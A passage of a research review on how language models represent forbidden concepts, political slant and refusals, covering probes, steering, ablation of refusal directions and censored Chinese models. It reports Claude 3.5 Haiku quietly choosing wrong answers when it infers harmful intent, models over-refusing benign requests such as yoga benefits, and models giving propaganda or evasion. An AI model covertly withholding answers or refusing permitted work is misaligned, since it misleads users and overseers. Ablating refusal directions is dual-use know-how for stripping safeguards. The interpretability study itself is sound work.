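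The probes were detecting more than the concept's name, because their readings also rose under indirect suppression, where the prompt describes the concept without naming it. Averaged over all tokens, readings in Llama-3.1-8B were up to 0.529 higher than for prompts where the concept was absent. In a comparison with two other models, the largest increases were 0.511 for Llama, 0.526 for Mistral-7B and 0.481 for Gemma-7B-IT.

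But the description itself contains words that hint at the concept, such as "white", "mammal" and "arctic". Mistral's largest increase was at layer 0, where an average over tokens reflects only which words the prompt contains. The study also didn't test a prompt that gives the description without forbidding it, such as "Include a large white mammal living in arctic regions", so the control can't show whether the prohibition strengthens the concept, weakens it or has no effect.

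The objection limits what the study shows about how models process a prohibition. It matters less for whether an instruction removes a topic from the model, because the later layers did not remove the concept, wherever it came from.

### Attention, word choice and rebound

On average, the model attended slightly less to the forbidden concept under suppression, although Ramnauth and Scassellati had expected it to attend more. The concept's tokens received about 1.0% of attention under suppression and 1.2% when the prompt asked for the concept. Some attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention step, attended more to it under suppression. The largest increase was 6.8 percentage points, in a head at layer 14.

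The comparison with the unrelated instruction about flowers had only seven pairs of prompts, and its average difference was not significant. The same head at layer 14 again showed the largest increase, 5.3 points. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so a few would reach that level of significance by chance. Some of the same heads stand out in both comparisons, though, which makes chance a less likely explanation for them.

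The evidence that the concept affects word choice is weak. Ramnauth and Scassellati scored how close each answer was in meaning to the concept:

| Condition | Average similarity to the concept | Answers that named it | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0.275 | 10.0% | 408 |
| Mentioned | 0.395 | 48.3% | 408 |
| Suppressed | 0.284 | 0% | 375 |
| Indirectly suppressed | 0.282 | 0% | 380 |
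| Unrelated | 0.299 | 12.3% | 408 |

Across matched pairs, suppression raised similarity by 0.012 compared with absent prompts, a small but statistically significant effect (d = 0.23). Ramnauth and Scassellati interpret this as leakage. For example, when they told the model not to mention self-harm, it often wrote about crisis management, safety planning and psychiatric care.

However, telling the model to avoid flowers, an unrelated topic, raised its answers' similarity to the target concept more than telling it to avoid the concept itself did. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Ramnauth and Scassellati excluded answers from the suppression results if they named the concept, but kept such answers in the other results. This exclusion may also explain the two zeros in the table, since those rows are missing 33 and 28 answers.

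Overall, Ramnauth and Scassellati did not find a full white bear effect, in which a concept is easier to detect when the prompt forbids it than when the prompt asks for it. A few attention heads and some early-layer readings did fit that pattern.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, reported a rebound in the probability of the forbidden word, not in hidden states. They told nine open models not to mention a word, then added up to 1,024 tokens of other text. In most of the models, the word was more probable soon after the instruction than after the longest stretches of text. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, showed little or no rebound. Because the study compared the same instruction at different distances, any recent mention of the word might produce the same result, with or without "do not".

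Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, avoided that problem by asking each question with and without the prohibition. He gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with one-word answers, such as one asking for the capital of France, and forbade the expected word. The model still used the word in 5% of samples when it was an unlikely answer without the prohibition, and in 44% when it was a very likely one. The prohibition made the word more probable (rebound) in 27% of the prompts where the model used it and 13% of those where it did not. In most failures, the prohibition lowered the word's probability, but not by enough.

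### Telling a model not to think about a word

When two instructions lead to different answers, the hidden states may differ simply because the model is writing different words. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first released in October 2025, Lindsey (2026) kept the answer the same by asking Anthropic's Claude models to write out a given sentence and either to think or not to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while writing it.

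Lindsey found a direction for each word by comparing the hidden state from a prompt about it with the average over many other prompts. He then measured how closely the hidden states of the written sentence matched that direction, using unrelated words as a baseline. In Claude Opus 4.1, about two thirds of the way through the layers, the match with "aquariums" was strong when the model was told to think about them and only slightly above zero when it was told not to. The match varied a lot with the sentence and the word, and it often spiked on particular tokens for no obvious reason.

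Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Even when told not to, most models represented it more strongly than the baseline words. This may again be because the prompt names the forbidden word but not the baseline words.

The negative wording alone doesn't explain the difference between the two instructions. When Lindsey tried prompts that mention the word without giving an order, such as "I don't often think about aquariums", the positive and negative versions differed much less or not at all. Offering a reward or threatening a punishment for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct order.

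The models differed in two respects:

- Earlier and less capable models typically had a larger gap between "think" and "don't think".
- In the Claude 3 models the word was still above the baseline at the final layer, where the model chooses its next token. In Opus 4.1 it had fallen back to the baseline by then, so it had effectively no influence on what the model wrote.

A probe on the final layer of Opus 4.1 could therefore miss a word that a probe on an earlier layer would find. Lindsey cautions that he used only a few prompt templates, and that the Claude models differ in many ways, which makes it hard to say what causes the differences in their results.

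*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) found a similar effect in a model that processes images as well as text. The model wrote the same short caption while instructed either to imagine a concept or not to think about it. In layers 37 to 61, the match with the named concept was stronger under "imagine" for 95% to 99% of concepts. For an unrelated concept, the figure was 35% to 59%, so the instruction mainly affected the concept it named.

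### Training a model to be neutral

Unlike an instruction, training applies to every conversation. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. Meta made the Instruct version by taking the base model, which had only learned to continue text, and training it further on example answers and on pairs of better and worse answers. This training scores what the model writes and sets no target for its hidden states. The Instruct model discusses politics but avoids taking sides. The base model completed "The Heritage Foundation promotes..." in the foundation's own voice, while the Instruct model called it a conservative think tank and listed its positions.

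A companion paper, *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026), trained the probes on the Instruct model's hidden states to tell Republican tweets from Democratic ones, using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. The probes read only the last token of each tweet. They were near chance at the first layer (AUC 0.53), passed 0.92 by layer 14 and reached 0.935 at layer 18. They started low because the model had to infer the party from the rest of the tweet, whereas the white bear readings were already high at layer 0 because the words themselves revealed the concept.

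In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam gave both models 84 sentence openings, most on politics, history or science and some on everyday subjects such as cooking a steak. She measured their hidden states at layer 18 along the probe's direction, on which positive values mean Republican.

| | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest reading | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest reading | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
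| Average | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |
| SAE features active on at least one prompt | 706 | 244 |
| Five policy features | Active on a few prompts | Zero on all 84 |

The base model's highest value comes from the Heritage Foundation prompt alone. Without that prompt, the base model's standard deviation would still be about 0.20, calculated from these figures, so the narrowing does not depend on one prompt.

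Tam concludes that training left the partisan structure intact and cut its connection to the output. Her measurements don't establish that the structure stayed intact, because she trained the probe only on the Instruct model and warns against interpreting the base model's readings along it as partisan leanings. The table shows that training changed the hidden states along the probe's direction. To show that a partisan structure in the base model survived, she would also need a probe trained on the base model.

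The prompt format may account for some of the narrowing. The Instruct model often started a new sentence instead of continuing the one it was given, which suggests that it received the openings as chat messages. If so, the last token before its answer was always the same formatting token, which alone would make the hidden states look more alike.

The readings also reflect more than partisanship. The Instruct model gave balanced answers, yet its average reading of 0.169 was higher than the 0.080 average for Republican tweets. Tam traces part of this high average to an SAE feature for formal, numbered, source-citing text, which made the largest contribution on 83 of the 84 prompts. Of the 20 tweets that activated this feature most strongly, 18 were Republican. A probe trained on those tweets can therefore use formality as a sign of party. Kumar and colleagues showed that this kind of slant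 can arise.

Tam found the five policy features by reading the tweets that activated them most. One responds to attacks on Joe Biden and another to progressive advocacy. In the Instruct model, all five were at zero on every prompt, which seems to contradict the idea that the structure survived. Tam stresses that they were not merely weaker, but her SAE keeps only the 64 strongest features for each hidden state and sets the rest to zero, so a weak feature can also show up as zero.

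The SAE learned these features from the Instruct model's hidden states as it read the tweets, so the features do become active in that model when the text is openly partisan. Their inactivity on the 84 prompts shows that the Instruct model processes a neutral opening differently from the base model, not that it has lost the ability to represent partisan content. The SAE was not trained on the base model's hidden states, so the count of 706 features may partly reflect a poor fit.

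### Whether training cut the connection to the output

Tam tested the second half of her claim by steering, adding single feature directions to the hidden states of both models at layer 18 while they completed 12 prompts. When she added the feature for attacks on Biden, the base model called diversity programmes in the federal government "a joke", while the Instruct model still gave a neutral description. Adding a fixed direction shifts the partisan reading by a fixed amount in any model, so the reading moved by exactly the same amount in both. Tam takes this as a sign that the representation still responds, but the result would hold whatever training had done.

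The companion paper gives a reason to doubt that the connection is cut. In that paper, Tam steered the same Instruct model along the whole partisan direction, with pushes of 15% to 30% of the hidden state's length, and its answers did change sides. When asked to complete "Medicare for All would", the model praised comprehensive coverage if pushed left, but if pushed right it predicted "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed an invented quotation to a Republican congressman. Steering also changed the answers to some prompts with no explicit political content, such as one about the American Dream, but not to those about cars or home energy.

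The two papers' results may differ because the interventions differed in size. At the highest strength in *The Neutral Mask*, steering the Biden feature moved the partisan reading by 1.46, and steering the whole direction moved it by 12. The smaller intervention was enough to change the base model's answers but not the Instruct model's. The Instruct model's answers did change when Tam steered the whole direction. Training therefore seems to have made the output much less sensitive to the partisan direction, but not independent of it.

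Both papers study one 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, and Tam notes that other training methods may have different effects. In this model, training on outputs changed the internal representations. Hidden states on political prompts became more uniform and different SAE features became active, but information about party remained easy to decode from partisan text.

### Information that is present and information that is used

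Tam also asked the Instruct model directly which party each tweet's author belonged to, and it was right 64.4% of the time. The probe's AUC of about 0.94 can't be compared directly with that figure, but the spread of its readings would correspond to an accuracy of roughly 83% if the two parties were equally common and their readings followed bell curves. Tam infers that the model encodes more about party than its answers show. However, the comparison favours the probe, because it learned from labelled tweets while the model answered without any examples. Some of the probe's accuracy may come from combining clues that the model never combines.

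A model may also contain a concept without using it, a distinction Bau draws. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, one for the blocked topic and one for street protest in general, and later layers use only the second. A probe could read the topic perfectly from the first number, but setting that number to zero would make the probe fail without changing any of the model's answers.

Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that a model may need to keep a forbidden concept active in order to check its answer for that concept. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and cannot establish this. The activation might help the model follow the instruction, or it might just be left over from reading it.

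Rana used an intervention called activation patching. He ran the same question with and without the prohibition, then copied hidden states from the run without it into the run with it. Copying early layers had no effect. Copying layers 20 to 27 (of 28) raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.38 in cases where the model had obeyed. The prohibition therefore takes effect through those late layers. Attention to the forbidden word was almost the same whether or not the model obeyed.

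Patching replaces the whole hidden state, though, so Rana's result doesn't isolate the role of the forbidden concept's representation. A narrower test would be to ablate only that concept's direction while the instruction is in force and check whether the model still obeys. The side effects of ablation make such a test hard to interpret. When Tam ablated the partisan direction, the model described Bernie Sanders neutrally but still called Medicare for All a step back for patient care. Its output on enlarging the Supreme Court included a newspaper byline with a real commentator's name and a date, which Tam counts as a fabrication.

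Tam suggests that the partisan slant may have remained because it is spread throughout the weights, because it occupies more than one direction, or because later layers restore it from other copies of the same information. In the last two cases, an ablation could have little effect on the answer even though the model relies on the concept.

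## How a model carries out a refusal

Refusal is easier to trace than political slant, because it is usually obvious whether a model has refused. Researchers run the model on two kinds of prompt, such as harmful and harmless requests, and compare the hidden states. This comparison gives only a correlation, so to test for a cause, they shift the hidden states along the difference they found and check whether the answer changes. They should also try a shift of the same size in a random direction, because any large enough disturbance can change an answer.

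### One direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, set the pattern for later work. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the hidden states of 128 harmful instructions and of 128 harmless ones, then subtracted:

r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless).

This is the difference between class averages, written δ in LEACE. Arditi and colleagues kept the version of r that had the strongest effect on refusal and changed the model's other behaviour least. They therefore chose r by its effect on the model's answers, whereas a probe is trained only to separate the prompts by class.

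Researchers calculated r, the average hidden state for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones, and added it to the hidden states of 100 harmless requests. For example, if the harmful average is (4, 1) and the harmless average is (1, 1), r is (3, 0), and a harmless request at (1, 2) moves to (4, 2). The models began to refuse requests they would normally answer. Gemma 7B, asked for three physical benefits of yoga, replied that it could not provide them because yoga can be dangerous. When the researchers instead removed the direction of r from the hidden states, the models refused far fewer harmful requests.

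The yoga reply shows why the direction is hard to interpret. The models normally refuse the harmful prompts and answer the harmless ones, so r could represent harmfulness, refusal or a mixture. Adding r may have made Gemma treat yoga as dangerous, or it may have made Gemma refuse and then cite danger as the reason.

### Different reasons for refusing

Models also decline harmless requests, for example when a user asks a text-only model to transcribe audio. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 categories of requests in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. These included hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, incomplete requests, requests that treat the model as a person, and harmless requests that models tend to refuse anyway. For each category, they took at least 32 prompts that call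 for a refusal or tend to provoke one, and an equal number of ordinary prompts. They then computed the difference between the model's average activations on the two sets, just before the answer.

The directions differed, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6. Those for hate speech and crime were nearly the same (0.917), but the general safety direction was not very similar to the one for incomplete requests (0.127).

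Some of this variety may come from the subject of the prompts rather than from the refusal, because the hidden state at the last prompt token still encodes the subject. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports a probe that uses only this state to sort harmful prompts into ten categories. Its average AUC was 0.937, compared with 0.497 when the labels were shuffled. The AUC was 0.903 at the first layer, so individual words probably account for much of the probe's performance.

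Joad and colleagues next steered both models along each direction. They chose 200 test prompts so that the unsteered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the benign ones. At the strongest settings, six of the directions gave these refusal rates:

| Direction | Gemma, harmful | Gemma, benign | Llama, harmful | Llama, benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
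| General safety | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Over-refusal | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Unsupported requests | 99% | 96% | 92% | 90% |
| Treating the model as a person | 100% | 97% | 88% | 85% |
| Incomplete requests | 98% | 88% | 65% | 70% |

Whichever direction Joad and colleagues used, refusals of harmful and benign requests rose together. They report broadly the same trade-off at weaker settings, where the directions have more room to differ than when the model refuses nearly everything. The directions from non-safety categories took effect more gradually.

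The choice of direction affected the wording more. Steering along the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it is not human, and the hate speech and crime directions produced moral judgements or disclaimers.

To explain why such different directions have similar effects, Joad and colleagues used SAEs for three of Gemma's layers, each with a dictionary of 16,384 features. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features that differed most in how often they activated on refused and answered prompts. The features that appeared on all 11 lists, which they call a shared core, numbered 591 in layer 9, 517 in layer 20 and 421 in layer 31. Many other features appeared on only one or a few lists and seemed to reflect particular styles or domains, such as legal disclaimers.

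If the lists were random draws from the dictionary, almost certainly no feature would appear on all 11, but this is a weak comparison because many features may never be active at the one token examined. A list of 1,000 can also include features that differ only slightly between the two kinds of prompt.

Steering with averages of the top refusal features gave a similar trade-off in Gemma, but random sets of features had much weaker effects. The account fits Llama less well. Steering Llama with the crime features made it refuse 98% of benign prompts but only 59% of harmful ones. Removing a refusal direction also had less effect in Llama, which Joad and colleagues attribute to redundant paths.

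The shared core could reconcile these results with those of Arditi and colleagues. Many directions may activate the same core, so pushing along any of them can trigger a refusal. One direction can control refusal even if the model does not represent every refusal in the same way.

### Harmfulness and refusal

To separate harmfulness from refusal, researchers need cases in which one occurs without the other. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. In Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, they compared the hidden states at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt. Between these positions are a few formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn.

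At each position, Zhao and colleagues checked whether the unusual cases were closer to the average harmful request that the model refused or to the average harmless one that it answered:

| Case | Last token of the request | Last token of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Closer to harmful, refused | Closer to harmless, answered |
| Harmless but refused | Closer to harmless, answered | Closer to harmful, refused |

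The request's last token seems to reflect harmfulness, and the prompt's last token seems to reflect whether the model is about to refuse. This pattern holds on average, not for every prompt. It suggests that some over-refusals happen even though the model represents the request as harmless.

Zhao and colleagues then computed a direction at each position, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. In Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between the two was about 0.1. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94% of these requests, and the refusal direction made it refuse 100%. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models.

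Since both directions can cause refusals, Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which the two directions should have opposite effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". One harmless request was how to kill the lights in a room. Steering Qwen2 along the harmfulness direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", as if the request had become harmful. Steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". This is better evidence that the directions are separate than a low cosine similarity between them, because the two interventions affected the model's answers differently.

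The effect does not appear in every model. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, ran a similar test on two other models. Steering along a harmfulness direction changed 33% of the answers from Qwen2.5-14B and 23% of those from Llama-3.1-8B. In a stricter test on Llama, which matched the size of the intervention and included random directions, the harmfulness direction changed no answers, though it pushed them slightly towards "safe".

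Another doubt is that a probe reading harmfulness at the request's last token might be responding to the token itself, such as a full stop. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured harmfulness at that position, as Zhao and colleagues had, and found that the identity of the token explained the readings in 71 of 75 training runs.

Zhao and colleagues also gave models further training that made them comply with harmful requests. The harmfulness readings hardly changed, which suggests that training can change whether a model complies without changing how it represents the harmfulness of a request. However, they report that the refusal readings were similarly stable. If the refusal reading stays the same while the model starts to comply, something else must also affect whether it refuses.

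### Where a refusal takes shape

The two positions show little about how a model gets from reading a harmful word to writing an apology. An earlier trace in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread follows a refused request about making a bomb. Features for bombs and weapons activated features for harmful requests and refusals, which made "I", the first word of the refusal, more likely.

In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied activation patching, which Rana had used to study forbidden words, to look for the places where a refusal forms. They ran Qwen2.5-3B on "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?", then copied hidden states from the bomb run into the cake run, one token and three consecutive layers at a time. If the model then refused to explain how to make a cake, the copied states were enough to cause a refusal.

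Copying the states for "How to make a" did nothing, because they are identical in both questions. Copying those for "bomb" caused refusals even from early layers, which is unsurprising since the word itself is harmful. Copying those for the question mark had a negligible effect in early layers but the strongest effect of all in middle layers. The effect weakened over later tokens and partly recovered at the last one. Hu and colleagues found the same pattern across 40 pairs of prompts, with the effect moving to deeper layers at later tokens.

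The question mark has no harmful meaning of its own, so its middle-layer states must have received information from "bomb". As in Rana's experiment, patching does not show what that information is. The copied states might contain a decision to refuse, or they might only indicate that the question is about a bomb.

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, separated recognising harm from refusing in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. The model often refused harmful requests in English but complied with them in an Indian language. It seems to have recognised the harm in both cases, because the harmfulness directions at layer 11 were very similar across languages, with an average cosine of 0.95 between Indian languages and 0.90 between them and English.

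The change that accompanied an actual refusal was almost at right angles to the harmfulness direction, with a cosine of at most 0.10 at any layer. It was small in early layers and largest in the last, layer 18. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the recognition of harm is shared across languages, while the later steps that produce a refusal differ.

Steering supports a causal link between harmfulness and refusal. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harmfulness direction in a single pass through the layers, a refusal became more likely at the next few layers, but the effect had disappeared by the output. When they added it again for every token the model wrote, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4% of benign requests. A random direction of the same size changed the response to about 13% of the harmful requests. The refusal direction cleanly separated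 refusals from other answers, but steering with it worked in at most one of five attempts.

*Knowing without Acting* (2026), however, reports that even extreme amplification of harm recognition did not increase refusal. The studies used different models and different methods to find their directions, so they may not have been steering the same thing. Sarvam-30B also reasons at length before answering, and Kompella and Mahajan have not tested whether their account of refusal during generation holds for other models.

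### Wrong answers to multiple-choice questions

A model can withhold information without saying that it is refusing. In *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic researchers Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option questions, all of which it answered correctly. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model was not reliably choosing the wrong option.

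Goel and colleagues first checked whether the statement had changed which answer the model represented as correct, using a feature that is active on correct options. The feature was less active overall when the statement expressed harmful intent, but it was still more active on the correct option in about 93% of cases. The model therefore gave most of its wrong answers while still representing the right one as correct.

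At each attention head, the current token has a query and each earlier token has a key, and the head attends most to the tokens whose keys best match the query. When Claude answers an ordinary question, a feature that represents the need for an answer contributes to the query, and the "correct answer" feature contributes to the key of the correct option. Certain heads therefore attend to that option and carry its letter forward to the current token.

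These heads often attended more to the wrong option than to the correct one. If a later layer had reversed a correct choice, they would still have attended mainly to the correct option. Goel and colleagues traced this to a feature they call "refuse and redirect". In other texts, it is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Here it contributed to the query and lowered attention to tokens with active harm-detection features. For this pair of features, the effect on attention was 3.4 standard deviations below the average of 1,000 random pairs.

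The refusal feature had almost no direct effect on the "correct answer" feature. The heads seem to have attended less to the correct option because the model represented it as harmful in that context. When Goel and colleagues strengthened a harm-detection feature on the wrong option instead, accuracy rose to 81%. Suppressing only the refuse-and-redirect feature restored accuracy to 93%. So the information needed for the right answer was still in the model and could still reach the output.

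Weakening a harm-detection feature on the correct option did not reliably restore the answer. Several features in different layers may detect harm, so the others compensate when one is weakened. Goel and colleagues also found that the refusal feature interacts with parts of the hidden states that their features do not capture. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary, comparing it to results a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

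### Does recognition come before the decision?

Claude's base model also answered all 129 questions correctly when Goel and colleagues added the harmful statements. Assistant training therefore led to the withholding, but it is unclear whether it created a new mechanism or extended an existing one. Joad and colleagues cite earlier evidence that base models already refuse many requests, which would suggest that it extended an existing one.

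Reblitz-Richardson tracked refusal and moral content through the training of OLMo-3-7B, whose developer publishes intermediate versions. The base model's closest equivalent to the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.155 with the final one, so most of the final direction formed during assistant training. The directions for moral content formed much earlier. Example-based training turned them by about 40 degrees, and later stages did not turn them further.

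A probe for moral content scored 100% at every stage. Refusal training therefore moved this representation but left it detectable, much as Tam found with party affiliation in Llama. The perfect scores also mean the test was too easy to reveal a partial loss.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the recognition and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B overlap most around layer 12 and separate in layers 20 to 28. It reports a similar structure in five model families. Intervening on one direction at middle layers is therefore likely to change the other.

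Refusal may also depend on different information in different models. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the hidden states between paired, matched requests and measured how much of a full swap's effect this reproduced. In OLMo-3, swapping 16 directions for moral content reproduced 66% of the effect on moral judgement but only 24% of that on refusal. Swapping a single harmfulness direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. OLMo-3 thus appears to refuse mainly because of a narrow harm signal, although with 42 pairs the 95% interval for the difference between judgement and refusal includes zero.

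In Llama-3.1-8B, the same kind of swap reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, so its refusals seem to draw on moral content much more broadly. Consistent with this, removing Llama's refusal direction lowered its accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60.4%, while removing random directions left it at 74.7%. Removing OLMo-3's refusal direction changed its accuracy by only 2 points.

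The timing of the decision also varies between models. Llama's decision seems to settle before layer 16, since removing harmful content at that layer no longer had a consistent effect. GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before it answers, and its decision could be changed later. When Reblitz-Richardson started that reasoning with an analysis that made a benign request look harmful, the model refused in all seven cases.

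The evidence supports a rough description of these models as recognising harm before refusing. Information about harm usually appears before the refusal and often remains when the model doesn't refuse. The evidence does not support the idea that recognition and refusal are cleanly separate modules, or that every model decides at a single point. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that, for a new model, refusal rates alone cannot distinguish a change in detection from a change in routing (Frank's terms). The paper limits its claims to behaviour, mainly because the evidence for its own probe was only correlational.

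Almost all of these experiments concern refusals based on harm rather than topic. A chemistry lesson and a request for weapon instructions can share a topic but differ in harm, and safety training encourages a model to distinguish them. A political block may cover every question about an event, including harmless ones, so the model would need to connect refusal to the event itself.

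## Politically censored models as a natural experiment

Chinese rules on political content let researchers study blocked topics without building a blocked model themselves. Because companies must restrict much of what the government already censors elsewhere, researchers know in advance which questions to ask. The facts about these topics are well documented outside China, so false answers are fairly easy to spot. Models of similar size and design also respond differently to the same question, and researchers can look for what differs inside them.

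Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe the Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023. A developer must pass a security assessment before offering a service to the public. It must also use lawful training data and prevent illegal content through screening and retraining. A Chinese model may therefore have several kinds of block at once, and its answers alone don't show which one caused a refusal.

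Nobody assigned the censorship rules to models at random, so this is not a controlled experiment. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compared ten models and cautions that models of different origins also differ in training data, architecture and alignment choices. Using closely matched requests, the paper found that Chinese models were more likely to refuse a request when it concerned China than when the same request concerned a foreign or fictional setting. They were also more likely to refuse requests to mobilise people than other requests, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. The blocked category therefore seems closer to "collective action in China" than to "criticism of China".

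### Missing information or learned refusal

Decades of censorship have removed much of the Chinese-language text about protests, so a Chinese model may have learned little about them that a block could hide.

Pan, a communication scholar at Stanford, and Xu, a political scientist at Princeton, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages the government had blocked, and events censored on social media. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five non-Chinese models refused at most 2.8% of the time.

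Pan and Xu tested the training-data explanation by asking the same questions in English. If gaps in Chinese-language text caused the refusals, the models should refuse much less in English. They did refuse less, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese models and the others. On 30 less sensitive questions, the Chinese models' refusal rates were much closer to those of the other models. A general lack of ability or a different commercial aim would probably have affected those questions too.

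Pan and Xu conclude that training data and market differences cannot fully explain the gap, but they acknowledge that they have not shown regulation to be the cause. The language test addresses gaps that come from censored Chinese text. It does not address gaps that arise when a developer removes documents about an event in every language, which can also happen and would affect English and Chinese answers alike. Because Pan and Xu questioned the models through the companies' APIs, they also could not distinguish refusals by a model from blocks applied outside it.

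Gaps in the training data would explain invented answers better than they would explain refusals. When asked about Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, one Chinese model described him as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. The models made these errors without any edit to their hidden states, so when an edited model gives a false answer, the edit is not always the cause.

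Frank found better evidence that a refusing model has the information by running the models himself with no filter around them. GLM-Z1-9B, from the Chinese company Zhipu, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 of his politically sensitive questions in English. In Chinese, it refused questions about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship. The weights were the same, so missing information cannot explain the refusals, at least for questions asked in both languages.

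### Why a perfect probe score proves little

Frank's main study covers nine open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Four Chinese developers made eight of them, and Microsoft made the ninth, Phi-4-mini. His 24 sensitive prompts cover Tiananmen, Tibet, Xinjiang, Hong Kong, COVID, and Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party, and each has a matched control.

Frank's probes classified all 48 prompts correctly in every model, at every layer he tested. He shows that this is almost no evidence that the models represent political sensitivity, because probes for food versus technology, science versus history, and geography versus music also scored 100%. Probes trained on the political prompts with randomly shuffled labels did too, from layer 3 of Qwen3-8B onwards.

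The probe has far more weights than training examples. If h is a prompt's hidden state, the probe only needs a weight vector w for which w·h equals 1 for every prompt labelled sensitive and −1 for the others. That gives 48 equations with 4,096 unknowns, which have a solution for any labels as long as no prompt's hidden state is a weighted sum of the others. The probe can therefore score perfectly on the training prompts because the hidden state is so large, regardless of what the model represents.

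In a more informative test, Frank trained the probe on five of the six topics and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each topic. With random labels, accuracy on held-out prompts is about 50%. With the real labels, average accuracy ranged from 93.8% to 100% across the eight models he reports, so something that distinguishes sensitive prompts about Tibet and Hong Kong also distinguishes those about Tiananmen.

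These figures come from each model's best-scoring layer, which Frank chose after seeing the results. The choice made little difference for six models but mattered more for the other two. Over a range of middle and late layers that he had set beforehand, GLM-4-9B averaged 78.8%, compared with 94.8% at its best layer, and Phi-4-mini averaged 83.3%, compared with 99.0%. The samples are also tiny. A single misclassified Xinjiang prompt would produce Qwen3-8B's score of 97.9%.

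All six topics concern China or its ruling party, so a probe that responds to "China" could pass a test on a held-out topic without detecting sensitivity. Phi-4-mini scored as high as most of the Chinese models despite having no known training in Chinese censorship, which fits this explanation. Testing the probe on harmless prompts about China, such as questions about its rivers or cooking, would help show whether it detects sensitivity or just the subject of China.

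### Detection, routing and output

Whether the probe detects "China" or "sensitive" matters less for deciding if a block removes a topic, because either way the information is still in the hidden states of models that go on to handle it very differently. Frank had people categorize the answers that four models gave to sensitive questions in Chinese, with 32 answers from each model. An answer could fall into several categories.

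| | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1-7B | GLM-4-9B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out probe accuracy | 99.0% | 93.8% | 94.8% | 99.0% |
| Accurate | 3% | 0% | 88% | 34% |
| Propaganda | 94% | 78% | 0% | 9% |
| Evasion | 12% | 41% | 3% | 59% |
| Refusal | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| Wrong facts | 22% | 34% | 0% | 19% |

Two people coded all 128 answers. Their agreement was perfect on refusals, good on propaganda, and only fair on evasion, so Phi-4-mini's 59% evasion rate is the least certain of the large figures.

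Frank explains the table with three stages: detection, routing and output. He thinks later training mostly changes routing and leaves detection unchanged. He calls this a descriptive framework and accepts that other internal arrangements could produce the same results.

The models also differ in what triggers a refusal. Frank wrote his questions at four levels, from neutral to provocative. Chinese models that refused did so even when asked neutrally what happened at Tiananmen Square, while Phi-4-mini refused only the more provocative wordings. The first pattern is what a topic block should produce, and the second is closer to the harm-based refusals that most tracing studies examine.

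Frank considers Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, the clearest case of detection without routing. Probes on its hidden states were highly accurate, but it refused none of the sensitive questions in English and 6.2% in Chinese. The evidence is weaker than he suggests. He left Yi out of his main results because of data quality problems, and he gives no held-out accuracy for it, so probes trained on shuffled labels might be just as accurate. He also gives no score for slant, and his results for other models show that a model that never refuses can still give slanted answers.

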